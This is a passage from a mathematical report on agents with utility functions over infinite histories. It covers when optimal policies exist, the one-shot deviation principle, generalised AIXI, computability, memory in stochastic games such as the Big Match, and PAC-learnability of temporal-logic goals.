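and therefore $V_n(\pi^*) \ge V^*$ for every $n$. As $n$ grows, $U_n$ converges to $u$ on every history, and because utilities are bounded, $V_n(\pi^*)$ converges to $V(\pi^*)$. So $\pi^*$ is worth at least $V^*$. "Green always" therefore has an optimal policy in every environment. An upper semicontinuous utility may jump up in the limit but never down, and only a downward jump can make a sequence of ever better policies converge to a bad one.

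### Always better one step later

Wyeth and Hutter give a cautionary example with such a downward jump, in which the utility is $1 - 1/t$ if the agent first presses at step $t$ and 0 if it never presses. Pressing at step 2 is worth 0.5, at step 10 0.9, and at step 100 0.99. The supremum is 1, but whenever the agent presses, it gets less than 1 and would have gotten more by waiting another step. As $t$ grows, the policies "press at step $t$" converge to "never press", which is worth 0.

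The policy of pressing at the first step $t \ge 1/\varepsilon$ is ε-optimal. For ε = 0.01, the agent presses at step 100. Every bounded utility has an ε-optimal policy for every ε > 0, by the definition of the supremum.

The agent also has to stick to the policy it chooses. Suppose at every step it compares the most it can get by pressing now with the supremum of what it can get by waiting. At step 100 these are 0.99 and 1, so it waits. The supremum is also higher at every later step, so the agent never presses and gets 0. It avoids this by fixing ε at the start and following one ε-optimal policy from then on.

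With the continuous utility $1/t$ for first pressing at step $t$, the agent should press at step 1. Changing the value of never pressing from 0 to 1 in the other example would also make that utility continuous, and never pressing would then be optimal.

A yes-or-no goal can lack an optimal policy for the same reason. Suppose a machine charges up while the agent waits. If the agent first presses the button at step $t$, the light turns green once with probability $1 - 1/t$, and otherwise it stays red forever. For the goal "green at some time", pressing at step $t$ is worth $1 - 1/t$, so again no policy is best. This machine has to count the steps without limit. If every press gave a green light, pressing at once would be optimal for the same goal, so upper semicontinuity is sufficient but not necessary for a best policy to exist.

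### Checking one change at a time

One way to test whether a policy is optimal is to change its action in one situation, leave the rest of the policy alone, and see whether the expected utility from that situation onwards goes up. The policy passes if no such change helps in any situation. For finite-horizon utilities, every policy that passes is optimal. Game theorists call this the *one-shot deviation principle*. It lets an agent check single actions instead of comparing whole policies, which is much less work.

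Without continuity the principle can fail. Let the utility be 1 if the agent presses at every step, and 0 otherwise. The policy "always wait" is worth 0. Changing its action in one situation, or in any finite number of situations, doesn't help, because the agent still waits at all other steps. So "always wait" passes the test, although "always press" is worth 1. This utility is upper semicontinuous, which guarantees that a best policy exists, but a policy can pass the test without being best.

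Lower semicontinuity is enough to make the test reliable. Suppose that a policy π passes the test but another policy π′ is better from some situation. Let the agent follow π′ from there up to step $n$ and π after that. The value of this hybrid is at least the expectation of the lower bound $L_n$ under π′, and this expectation converges to the value of π′ as $n$ grows. So for large enough $n$ the hybrid still beats π, and it departs from π in only finitely many situations. We can undo these departures one at a time, starting with the latest. The agent follows π after the latest departure, so that departure is a single change to π, and because π passes the test, restoring π's action there does not lower the value. Repeating this step turns the hybrid into π without lowering the value, which contradicts the hybrid being better than π.

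The test has to include situations that the policy never reaches. With the utility $1 - 1/t$, take the policy "press at step 10, and never press after that". No single change helps in the situations that this policy reaches. But if the agent had missed step 10, the policy would earn 0, while a press at step 11 would earn 10/11. The policy therefore fails the test, as does every policy for this utility.

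| Utility | Upper semicontinuous | Lower semicontinuous | Best policy | Policies that pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t$ for a first press at step $t$ | Yes | Yes | Press at step 1 | Only optimal ones |
| $1 - 1/t$ for a first press at step $t$ | No | Yes | None | None |
| 1 for pressing at every step | Yes | No | Always press | "Always wait" among others |
| 1 for pressing infinitely often | No | No | Always press | "Always wait" among others |

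The same question arises in games with several players. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player, at any point in the game, can gain by changing their own strategy from then on. In *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015) prove that the one-step test is valid in games without chance or hidden moves if preferences are lower semicontinuous. They credit Charles Blair with a similar result for a single player in 1984.

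In their counterexample, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. If someone stops at step $t$, both players get $-1/t$ if $t$ is odd and $1/t$ if it is even. If nobody ever stops, both get 1. Suppose that player 1, who moves at odd steps, always continues, and player 2 always stops. The game ends at step 2 with 1/2 for each. Player 1 would get a negative payoff by stopping, and if player 2 continued just once, the game would end two steps later with a smaller payoff. Neither player can gain by changing a single move, but player 2 could double the payoff by always continuing.

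The usual assumption that rules out such cases is *continuity at infinity*, from Fudenberg and Levine's *Subgame-perfect equilibria of finite- and infinite-horizon games* (1983). A game satisfies it if, for every positive error, there is a horizon such that any two histories that agree up to it have payoffs within that error of each other. When each move has finitely many options, this is equivalent to continuity, as Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger confirm. Fudenberg and Levine also show that equilibria of the infinite game are limits of approximate equilibria of finite-horizon games. For a single agent, this means solving the problem up to later and later horizons and taking the limit of the resulting plans.

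Samson Abramsky and Viktor Winschel claimed in 2017 to have proved the one-shot deviation principle without any continuity assumption. In *Infinite Horizon Extensive Form Games, Coalgebraically* (2021), Capucci, Ghani and colleagues argue that this is not entirely true, because the proof uses a notion of equilibrium closer to the one-step test itself. Continuity is still needed to show that strategies passing the test form an equilibrium in the standard sense. The one exception is when each player moves only finitely often in every play. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger need no continuity in that case, because each player has a last decision from which to work backwards, which an agent that acts for ever does not have.

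### AIXI with a general utility function

The existence proof applies to AIXI even though AIXI doesn't know its environment, because a weighted average of environments behaves like a single environment. Wyeth and Hutter's generalised AIXI therefore always has an optimal policy under the continuity they require.

Alex Mennen made a related proposal in 2012, which Wyeth and Hutter cite. His utility function depends on the agent's actions and the program that generates its environment, rather than on the agent's observations. It can therefore distinguish a machine that works from one whose light someone has rewired, even if both show the same lights. Mennen also found that a best policy may not exist, so he added a continuity condition. For each program, if a sequence of action sequences converges, their utilities must converge to the utility of the limit. He proved that a best policy exists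 if this condition holds and utilities are bounded.

AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and a program may predict the first ten lights and then run forever without predicting the eleventh. No algorithm can identify all the programs that do this. Such a hypothesis gives the first ten lights more probability than it gives all their one-step continuations combined. Wyeth and Hutter compare two ways of treating the missing probability.

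One is to read it as the chance that the agent dies, or that the interaction ends for some other reason. The utility function must then score finite histories as well as infinite ones, and expected utility is an ordinary average over both. The other is to read it as ignorance about what comes next. The hypothesis ν then stands for a whole set of probability distributions, namely all those that give every set of histories at least as much probability as ν does. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy by a *Choquet integral*, a kind of average that still works when probabilities do not add up to 1. Here it equals the lowest expected utility in the set:

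$$\oint u\,d\nu = \min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_p[u].$$

The agent thus assumes the worst wherever the hypothesis makes no prediction.

The two readings can rank policies differently. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 for a safe action and 2 for a risky one that half the time ends the interaction, always playing safe is worth 1. If ending means death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Under the ignorance reading, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step, because the example has no smaller reward. The risky policy then gets at least 1 per step, plus an extra 1 at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$. With weights $2^{-t}$ this comes to

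$$1 + \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t} = \tfrac{4}{3},$$

so the agent should take the risk. If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst case would be a reward of 0 for ever, and both readings would give 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two always agree for discounted sums of non-negative rewards that include 0.

They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, but they admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. The ignorance reading has a computational advantage. If the utility is continuous and a program can approximate both the utility and the probabilities from below, a program can also approximate the optimal value from below. It multiplies lower bounds on the probability of each prefix by lower bounds on the utility of its continuations, and both bounds improve with more computing time. The current version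 of this theorem assumes continuity and no longer derives it from lower semicomputability. Under the death reading, this approximation can fail when rewards may be negative, because discovering that a history is more likely to continue can then lower its estimated value.

### Unbounded utilities

The existence proof assumes that utilities are bounded. This assumption is essential for an agent like AIXI, because an unbounded utility can make the expected utility of every policy infinite or undefined. De Blanc proves that this happens when the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability with a computable lower bound, and a program can find history prefixes that guarantee arbitrarily high utility.

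His proof uses environments that ignore the agent's actions. For any number $m$, a program can search for a prefix that guarantees a utility above $m$ and then show it to the agent. A short program can specify an extremely large $m$. Let $B(j)$ be the largest number that any of the first $j$ programs in a list prints. No computable function stays above $B$ for ever, because a program could otherwise compute that bound and print a larger number. The probabilities of the corresponding environments shrink no faster than some computable function, while their utilities grow like $B(j)$. Infinitely many of these environments therefore each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility, whatever the policy. The same holds after any finite number of observations, so the agent can't avoid the problem by learning.

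For continuous utilities, this problem arises only if a step can have infinitely many possible observations, which de Blanc allows. In the earlier example, where the utility equals a number that the machine displays at the start, no policy has finite expected utility under such a prior.

### A best policy that no program can follow

Even when an optimal policy exists, finding it may be beyond any program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, measure how far out of reach AIXI is. A function is *limit computable* if a program can produce a sequence of answers that converges to the right one, though it may never know how close it is. Leike and Hutter hold that any useful ideal of a perfect agent should meet at least this standard. They prove that AIXI with discounted rewards, as Hutter originally defined it, does not. (The proof assumes a particular choice of the programming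 language that defines the prior.)

The original definition counts rewards only on histories that never end, so a policy that always takes the risk in the example above would be worth 0. To compare policies, the agent would also have to know which hypotheses never stop predicting. Leike and Hutter remove this problem with a recursive definition that counts each reward as it arrives, which makes the same policy worth 2/3.

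The other reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Choosing between them is easy once the tie is known, but the computation to establish the tie may never finish. An agent that accepts an ε-optimal policy doesn't need to detect ties. Under the recursive definition, ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable but not computable. Their bounds leave open whether exactly optimal AIXI is limit computable under the same definition.

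Ties cause trouble even in a known, computable environment. Suppose the machine picks a number $k$ by tossing a fair coin until it lands heads, and shows $k$ to the agent as $k-1$ red lights followed by a green one. At the next step the agent bets on what the $k$-th program prints on input $k$, pressing to bet on 1 or waiting to bet on 0. The machine then runs the program, shows one green light if the program prints the number the agent bet on, and otherwise stays red. Utility is the discounted count of green lights, which is continuous and easy to compute.

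An optimal policy must bet correctly whenever the program prints 0 or 1. If the program prints neither, both bets are equally good. Suppose some program $D$ computed an optimal policy. We could then write a program that reads $k$, uses $D$ to find the agent's bet for that $k$, and prints the opposite. This program has a number in the list, and when the machine shows that number, the agent bets wrongly.

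An ε-optimal policy for this machine is computable. The agent simulates the program until any later green light would add less than ε to its utility, bets on the output if there is one by then, and otherwise presses. This agrees with Leike and Hutter's general result for discounted rewards that, when the environment is known and computable, ε-optimal choices are computable, while exactly optimal ones are limit computable.

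## Pursuing a limit goal in a known environment

A finite agent may be able to pursue goals such as "eventually always green" or a high long-run average, even though no prefix of a history gives a useful estimate of either. To choose an action, the agent only has to compare the expected utilities of its policies.

### A machine with three states

In a *Markov decision process*, the environment is always in some state, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next observation and state. We assume there are finitely many states and that the agent can see the current one. A *memoryless* policy chooses each action based only on the current state.

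Suppose that the machine with the button has three states:

- *Locked*: the light is green for ever, whatever the agent does.
- *Broken*: the light is red for ever, whatever the agent does.
- *Loose*: if the agent waits, the light is green with probability 0.9 and the machine stays loose. If the agent presses, the light is red at that step, and the machine locks with probability 0.08, breaks with probability 0.02, and otherwise stays loose.

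The machine starts loose, and only the agent's action in this state matters.

| Action while the machine is loose | Expected long-run average | Chance of "eventually always green" |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0.9 | 0 |
| Always press | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Press with probability 0.01, otherwise wait | 0.8 | 0.8 |

No policy does better than 0.9 on the average or 0.8 on "eventually always green", even if it remembers the whole past. Let $x$ be the probability that the machine ever stops being loose under a given policy. The machine locks with probability $0.8x$ and stays loose for ever with probability $1-x$. Infinitely many presses would almost surely lock or break the machine, so if it stays loose, the agent only waits from some step onwards, the light is red infinitely often, and the light's average is 0.9. The chance of "eventually always green" is therefore $0.8x$, which is highest at $x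 = 1$. The expected average is $0.8x + 0.9(1-x)$, which is highest at $x = 0$.

The two goals require opposite actions, and the agent can work out both without scoring any history. It could do the same in any finite Markov decision process. Main and Randour recall that some policy without memory or randomness maximises the expected long-run average, and that for each *parity* goal, some such policy maximises the chance of meeting it. A parity goal assigns each state a whole number and is met if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Assigning 0 to green states and 1 to red ones gives "eventually always green", and changing green's number to 2 gives "infinitely often green".

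With $m$ states and $k$ actions, there are at most $k^m$ deterministic memoryless policies, so one of them is the best. An earlier machine left the agent without a best policy for "green at some time", but that machine had to count waiting steps without limit.

### Goals that need some memory

Some goals depend on more than the current state. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. At home the car can stay or drive to the station, and from the station it has to drive home. If a memoryless policy never sends the car to the station, the car makes no visits, and if it sends the car there with any positive probability, the car almost surely makes infinitely many. No memoryless policy therefore achieves the goal, although it is easy to achieve with a policy that remembers whether the car has already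 visited the station.

The standard remedy is to run an automaton for the goal alongside the environment. Here the automaton has three states, for no visits, one visit, and more than one. Each pair of a location and an automaton state is a state of a larger decision process, in which a memoryless policy is again enough. That policy is to drive to the station if there have been no visits, and otherwise to stay at home.

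In the larger process, the agent can replace the limit goal with the goal of reaching a suitable set of states. An *end component* is a set of states, with some permitted actions in each, that let the agent stay in the set for ever and get from any of its states to any other. It is *accepting* if visiting all its states infinitely often fulfils the goal. Almost surely, a history fulfils the goal exactly when it enters an accepting end component and never leaves. The agent therefore maximises its chance of reaching such a component and then stays there.

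Memory can also help an agent that has two goals. Suppose an operator of the three-state machine wants an expected average of at least 0.85 and at least a 40 per cent chance of "eventually always green". No memoryless policy achieves both, because each gives either an expected average of 0.9 and a probability of 0, or 0.8 for both. An agent that tosses a fair coin before the first step to decide whether to always wait or always press achieves exactly 0.85 and 0.4. Main and Randour prove that, for $d$ goals with bounded utilities, a random choice among at most $d+1$ deterministic policies can match the expected values of any policy.

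### Approximation on average

There is a general reason why knowing the probabilities helps so much. A known environment and a fixed policy together give one probability distribution over histories. Under that distribution, every bounded measurable utility is close on average to some finite-horizon utility. (A utility is *measurable* if events such as "the utility is above 1/2" have well-defined probabilities. All the utilities in this report are measurable.)

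To prove this for yes-or-no goals, call a goal *nearly finitary* if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some finitary goal differs from it only on a set of histories with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Finitary goals are nearly finitary, and so is the complement of any nearly finitary goal, with the same error. Take a countable union of nearly finitary goals $G_1, G_2, \dots$. For some $N$, the first $N$ goals cover all of the union except a part with probability at most $\varepsilon/2$. Approximate each of these $N$ goals with an error of at most $\varepsilon/(2N)$. The union of the $N$ approximations is finitary, and its total error is at most $\varepsilon$. All Borel goals are built from finitary ones by complements and countable unions, so every Borel goal is nearly finitary, whatever its rank.

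A utility $u$ between 0 and 1 is within $1/k$ of the average of the $k$ yes-or-no goals "$u$ is at least $j/k$", for $j = 1, \dots, k$. Approximating each goal gives a finite-horizon utility $v$ with

$$\mathbb{E}\,|u(h) - v(h)| \le \varepsilon.$$

A natural choice of $v$ is the expected utility given the first $n$ steps. By Lévy's theorem about conditional probabilities, extended to expectations, this converges to the true utility with probability 1 as $n$ grows. Lusin's theorem describes the same situation in terms of continuity. For every $\delta > 0$, there is a closed set of histories with probability at least $1-\delta$ such that the utility restricted to that set is continuous. A utility can therefore be discontinuous at every history and still cause an observer little trouble, because most of the histories that show its discontinuity are so unlikely.

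The three-state machine shows how long the horizon is. If the agent always presses, each step settles the light for good with probability $p = 0.1$. The chance that it is still undecided after $n$ steps is

$$(1-p)^n,$$

which first falls below 0.01 at $n = 44$. An observer who waits 44 steps and then reports whether the machine has locked is wrong with probability below 0.01. The smallest possible worst-case error is still 1/2.

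If the agent presses with probability 0.01 at each step, then $p = 0.001$ and the observer has to wait 4,603 steps. Both policies have an 80 per cent chance of fulfilling the goal. For small $p$ the required number of steps is about $4.6/p$, so it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0.

The horizon needed therefore depends on the policy and the environment, and no single horizon works for every policy, even in a fixed environment. On the three-state machine, for example, one policy might always wait, and another might wait for $n$ steps and then always press. Their expected values are equal under any utility $v$ with horizon $n$, but their chances of "eventually always green" are 0 and 0.8, so the average error of $v$ is at least 0.4 under one of them. If the utility is continuous, however, one horizon is long enough for every policy in every environment.

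### Opponents who take turns

An agent with an opponent may know all the rules and still not know the probability distribution over histories, which depends on what the opponent does. It needs a strategy that works against every opponent. Martin's determinacy theorem guarantees that in every turn-based game with a Borel goal, one of the two players has a winning strategy, but that strategy may have to depend on the entire past.

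If a finite automaton can recognise a goal, a player who can win needs only finite memory to do so. Büchi and Landweber (1969) proved this in *Solving sequential conditions by finite-state strategies*, which solved a problem that Alonzo Church had posed. As Wolfgang Thomas states their theorem, an algorithm can decide whether a given player can win and, if so, construct a finite automaton that plays a winning strategy. In his example, a player has to visit positions 2 and 6 of a graph infinitely often. Whenever play reaches position 1, the player alternates between moving to 2 and moving to 7, which requires one bit of memory to record the previous choice.

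*History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) presents a modern proof that combines the game with an automaton for the goal, much as in the petrol example. The result is a parity game, in which the winner needs no memory. In the original game, the winner tracks the automaton's state and follows the memoryless strategy of the combined game.

The goal of a high long-run average is not ω-regular, so this theorem doesn't cover it. But it is easier in one respect, because both players can play optimally without memory. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1979), in *Positional Strategies for Mean Payoff Games*, proved this for players who take turns moving a pawn along the edges of a finite directed graph. Each edge has a number, and the payoff is the long-run average of the numbers on the edges the pawn crosses.

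One approach compares the infinite game with a finite one that stops as soon as the pawn returns to a position it has already visited. The payoff is the average value of the edges on the loop just closed. Suppose the maximising player can guarantee at least $v$ in the finite game. In the infinite game, this player follows the same strategy but forgets each loop once it closes. If the pawn goes from A to B to C and back to B, the player carries on as if the pawn had just arrived at B from A.

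Every forgotten loop has an average of at least $v$. In a graph with $N$ positions, fewer than $N$ edges lie outside the forgotten loops at any time. If the numbers on the edges are between 0 and 1, the running average after $n$ moves is therefore at least

$$v\left(1 - \frac{N}{n}\right),$$

which tends to $v$. The minimising player can argue in the same way, so the two games have the same value, and the choice between liminf and limsup makes no difference to it. This strategy still has to remember a loop-free path, and removing that last bit of memory takes more work. Björklund, Sandberg and Vorobyov (2004), in *Memoryless determinacy of parity and mean payoff games*, do this for both kinds of game by proving that the finite versions already have memoryless winning strategies.

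Ohlmann (2023), in *Positionality of mean-payoff games on infinite graphs*, points out that all the usual proofs need a finite graph. The result can fail on an infinite one, even without an opponent. For example, suppose a traveller on an endless road earns 0 for each step outwards. At distance $k$, the traveller can turn onto a detour that leads back to the start in $k^2$ steps, each earning 1. Always turning at distance 9 gives an average of 81/90, or 0.9, and any fixed turning point gives less than 1. Turning one step later on every trip gives an average of exactly 1, but the traveller must remember which trip it is.

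### The Big Match

Memory also becomes essential if the players move at the same time. In 1957 Dean Gillette introduced a game called the Big Match. At every step player 2 chooses 0 or 1, and player 1 predicts the choice without seeing it. A correct prediction earns player 1 a point. The first time player 1 predicts 1, however, that prediction determines all later payoffs. If it is right, player 1 earns a point at that step and every later one, and if it is wrong, player 1 never earns another.

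Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin at every step. If both know how many steps the game lasts, player 1 can also guarantee 1/2. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, give the rule: with $k$ steps left, predict 1 with probability $1/(k+1)$. This works for one step. If it works for $k-1$ steps, then player 1's expected total over $k$ steps is

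$$\frac{k}{k+1}\left(1 + \frac{k-1}{2}\right) = \frac{k}{2} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{1}{k+1}\cdot k + \frac{k}{k+1}\cdot\frac{k-1}{2} = \frac{k}{2},$$

depending on whether player 2 now chooses 0 or 1.

The infinite game has no last step to count back from. Suppose player 1 decides using only the step number. Player 2, who knows this strategy, chooses 0 until the chance of a future freeze is below 0.01, and 1 from then on. If the game freezes during the first phase, player 1's prediction is wrong. If it never freezes, player 1 wrongly predicts 0 at every step of the second phase. The long-run average is therefore 0 with probability above 0.99. A finite memory without a step counter is equally useless. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) repeats the known result that neither kind of strategy is near-optimal against an unrestricted opponent.

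David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a near-optimal strategy in 1968. Player 1 fixes a number $N$ and keeps a counter $m$, which starts at $N$, goes up by 1 whenever player 2 chooses 0, and goes down by 1 whenever player 2 chooses 1. At each step player 1 predicts 1 with probability $1/(m+1)^2$. To see why this works, let

$$\varphi(m) = \frac{m}{2(m+1)},$$

and replace this number by 1 once player 1 has frozen the game with a right prediction, and by 0 after a wrong one. For $m \ge 1$,

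$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{(m+1)^2}\right)\varphi(m+1) = \varphi(m) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{(m+1)^2} + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{(m+1)^2}\right)\varphi(m-1) = \varphi(m).$$

So whether player 2 chooses 0 or 1, the number stays the same on average. At $m = 0$, player 1 predicts 1 for certain, and the number cannot fall below $\varphi(0) = 0$. If the game never freezes, the counter therefore never reaches 0. Player 2's ones then never outnumber their zeros by $N$ or more, so player 1's long-run average is at least 1/2. Since $\varphi$ is always below 1/2, the expected average is at least $\varphi(N)$, which is 0.49 when $N = 49$.

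Larger values of $N$ bring the guarantee closer to 1/2, but no strategy guarantees 1/2 itself. In the same game with discounted payoffs, player 1 can guarantee 1/2 without memory. For γ = 0.99, player 1 does this by predicting 1 with probability 1/101 at every step.

In Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy, the number of values the counter can take grows in proportion to the number of steps. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký (2016), in *The Big Match in Small Space*, reduced this number by updating the counter only at randomly sampled steps. With high probability, the number of memory states their strategy needs after $n$ steps grows only like a power of $\log n$. If player 1 cares about the limsup of the average and not the liminf, the memory can grow as slowly as one likes, as long as it is unbounded.

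Player 1 needs a clock to play near-optimally here with a fixed finite memory. In "The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory", Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman prove that the step number and two memory states suffice for a near-optimal strategy. Player 1 divides the game into longer and longer epochs and uses the bit to test player 2's choices within each. Player 1 must update the bit at random and keep it hidden from player 2.

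The secrecy is essential, because Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, prove that if player 2 can see the memory state, every strategy with finitely many states is worthless in the Big Match, even with a clock. They also show that about $\log n$ visible states in the first $n$ steps are enough for near-optimal play, in the Big Match and in every other game with finitely many states and actions. At each step, the player acts as if payoffs were discounted, with a discount factor set by the memory state. The player tends to become more patient after good results and less patient after bad ones. The memory state changes only with a small probability at each step, which keeps the number of states low.

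Their strategy achieves a near-optimal average in every sufficiently long finite game. They leave open whether so little visible memory can also secure the liminf of the average in the infinite game, and whether a finite amount of memory, hidden from the opponent, is enough in all such games.

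## Learning to pursue a goal in an unknown environment

An agent that knows its environment's probabilities can work out a good policy before it acts. Otherwise, it has to estimate them from a finite number of tries. Small errors in these estimates do little harm if the utility is continuous, but for a limit goal, a policy's value may depend entirely on whether a probability is zero or one in a million.

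### Probably approximately correct

Suppose the environment is again a finite Markov decision process whose current state the agent can see. The agent knows the states, the actions and the utility function, but not the transition probabilities. It first collects samples. At each step it either takes an action and observes the next state, or resets the environment to its initial state. It then uses the samples to choose a policy. We evaluate only this policy, not how well the agent does while sampling.

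A utility is *PAC-learnable* (for "probably approximately correct") if one learning algorithm and one function $C$ work for all such environments. For every error $\varepsilon > 0$ and every failure probability $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the algorithm must take at most

$$C\bigl(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}, \tfrac{1}{\delta}, |S|, |A|\bigr)$$

samples and, with probability at least $1-\delta$, output an ε-optimal policy. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, traces the framework to Leslie Valiant's work on classification.

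The function $C$ may depend on the utility but not on the transition probabilities, so the agent must know in advance how many samples are enough. Suppose the utility is 1 if the light is green at step 1 and 0 otherwise, and the agent doesn't know how likely green is after pressing or after waiting. By Hoeffding's inequality, if the agent tries each action 877 times, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that both estimates are within 0.05 of the true probabilities. The action with the higher estimate then has an expected utility within 0.1 of the best. 877 tries are enough whatever the two probabilities are. The agent will probably miss an effect of pressing that occurs once in a million tries, but such an effect changes the value of pressing by at most a millionth.

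### Learning a continuous utility

In their 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues proved that every continuous utility is PAC-learnable. Their method reduces the task to a problem that other researchers had already solved:

1. Find a common horizon $H$ for the error $\varepsilon/3$.
2. Replace the utility by its finite-horizon approximation, which patches each history with a fixed continuation after $H$ steps.
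3. Turn every prefix of up to $H$ steps into a state of a new decision process. An action leads from a prefix to one of its one-step extensions, with the same probability as in the original environment. The reward is 0 before step $H$, and at step $H$ it is the finite-horizon utility of the prefix.
4. Run ORLC, a learning algorithm for finite-horizon rewards that Christoph Dann and colleagues published in 2019, with an allowed error of $\varepsilon/3$.

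The rewards in the new process depend only on its current state, as ORLC requires, because each state contains the whole past. The finite-horizon utility may undervalue the best policy by $\varepsilon/3$ and overvalue the learned one by $\varepsilon/3$. With ORLC's own error, the total is at most $\varepsilon$. (The published proof allows $\varepsilon/2$ in each step, because it counts the error from the cut only once. The theorem is still correct.)

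For a process with $|S|$ states, ORLC needs about

$$\left(\frac{|S||A|H^3}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{|S|^2|A|H^4}{\varepsilon}\right)\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

samples, up to logarithmic factors. No transition probability appears in this bound. But the states are now prefixes, and there are very many of them. For the discounted count with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.03, the horizon is 44 steps, and the machine with the button and the light has about $3 \times 10^{26}$ prefixes of that length.

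The proof so far assumes that the horizon and the exact utility of each patched history are known. If the utility is computable, a program can find the horizon by the search described earlier and approximate the utility of each patched history as closely as needed. The whole procedure is then a single program whose number of computing steps is also bounded in advance. Yang and colleagues used this theorem to show that three objectives from the literature are PAC-learnable, namely discounted rewards that depend on the state of a finite automaton and two discounted versions of temporal logic.

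### Two mirror-image machines

An agent whose goal is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "at some time" and "always", tries to maximise the probability that its history satisfies the formula.

In their earlier paper, Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed, finite number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is satisfied. These finitary goals are the continuous LTL goals, so for LTL goals continuity is necessary as well as sufficient for PAC-learnability.

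The proof that the other LTL goals are not learnable uses a pair of environments that differ only in which action is right. In a version with the button and the light, both machines start in the same state, with a red light. In machine A, each press turns the light green for ever with probability $p$, and each wait breaks the machine with probability $p$, leaving the light red for ever. Otherwise the machine stays in its starting state. In machine B, the effects of pressing and waiting are swapped. For the goal "green at some time", always pressing succeeds with probability 1 in machine A and 0 in machine B, and always waiting does the reverse.

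No policy is ε-optimal in both machines when $\varepsilon < 1/2$. Under any policy, some action almost surely settles the outcome, and until then the two machines behave identically. The policy succeeds in machine A if that action is a press, and in machine B if it is a wait. Its two success probabilities therefore add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed $1/2$.

Suppose a learner takes $N$ samples without knowing which machine it has. The chance that it sees the machine leave the undecided state even once is at most

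$$1-(1-p)^N,$$

which is about 0.1 per cent for $N = 1{,}000$ and $p = 10^{-6}$. If it sees no such change, its samples are equally likely in both machines and do not help it to tell them apart. In at least one of the machines, its chance of choosing an ε-optimal policy is then at most 1/2. Its overall probability of failure in that machine is at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$. For this to be no more than $\delta$, the learner needs

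$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

| $p$ | Samples needed for δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | at least 22 |
| 0.01 | at least 230 |
| 0.001 | at least 2,302 |
| 0.000001 | at least 2.3 million |

As $p$ shrinks, this number grows without limit while ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions stay the same, so no function $C$ of those four quantities can be large enough. The bound holds even for a learner that can sample any action in any state without having to reach that state first.

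The same machines cause no difficulty when the count is discounted. For γ = 0.9 and $p = 10^{-6}$, always taking the right action has value $p/(1-\gamma(1-p))$, or about 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1, while always taking the wrong one has value 0. Every policy is therefore 0.01-optimal, so the learner needs no samples.

The machines can be adapted to other goals by changing what the light shows. For "eventually always green", the light is green while the machine is undecided, and then either stays green for ever or turns red for ever. Yang and colleagues prove that such a construction exists for every LTL goal that isn't finitary. They find a repeating pattern and one fixed alternative ending, such that switching to the ending after any number of repetitions reverses whether the goal would have been met by repeating the pattern for ever. Rajeev Alur and colleagues independently proved a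 weaker result, that at least one safety goal is not PAC-learnable.

The long-run average isn't PAC-learnable either. In the original pair of machines, the average is 1 if the light turns green for ever and 0 if the machine breaks, so the same proof applies.

### Fifteen learning algorithms

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms for learning LTL goals. They combined five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning rules, which gave 15 algorithms. They ran these in a mirror-image environment and on a small grid with traps.

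In the first environment, $p$ took five values from 0.1 to 0.001 and $N$ took 21 values from 10 to 100,000. For each of the 105 combinations, they repeated the training many times to estimate the probability that the learned policy was 0.1-optimal. For every value of $p$, this probability rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as $N$ grew. The smaller $p$ was, the more samples the algorithms needed to reach a 90 per cent success rate. The theoretical minimum for that rate rises from 16 samples at $p = 0.1$ to 1,609 at $p = 0.001$. The results on the grid were similar.

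The algorithms in these experiments succeeded once $N$ was large enough for the given $p$, so the experiments don't show that learning is impossible. In practice, however, a user who doesn't know $p$ can't tell which curve applies.

### A discontinuous utility that is easy to learn

Outside LTL, a utility can be PAC-learnable without being continuous. Yang and colleagues give an example in which a single sequence has utility 0 and all others have utility 1. As a sequence of lights, the exception is

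$$\text{GR}\quad\text{GGR}\quad\text{GGGR}\quad\text{GGGGR}\quad\dots$$

with one more green light in each block. The utility is discontinuous there, because every prefix of this sequence also begins sequences with utility 1.

This utility can be learned without any samples. A memoryless policy in a finite environment produces a Markov chain with finitely many states, which are too few to track ever longer blocks. The chain therefore produces the forbidden sequence with probability 0, so every memoryless policy has the optimal value of 1. Yang and colleagues claim that all policies have value 1 in every environment, but this overlooks policies with unlimited memory. If pressing always gives green and waiting always gives red, such a policy can produce the forbidden sequence and score 0. The utility is still learnable, because the learner can output a memoryless policy.

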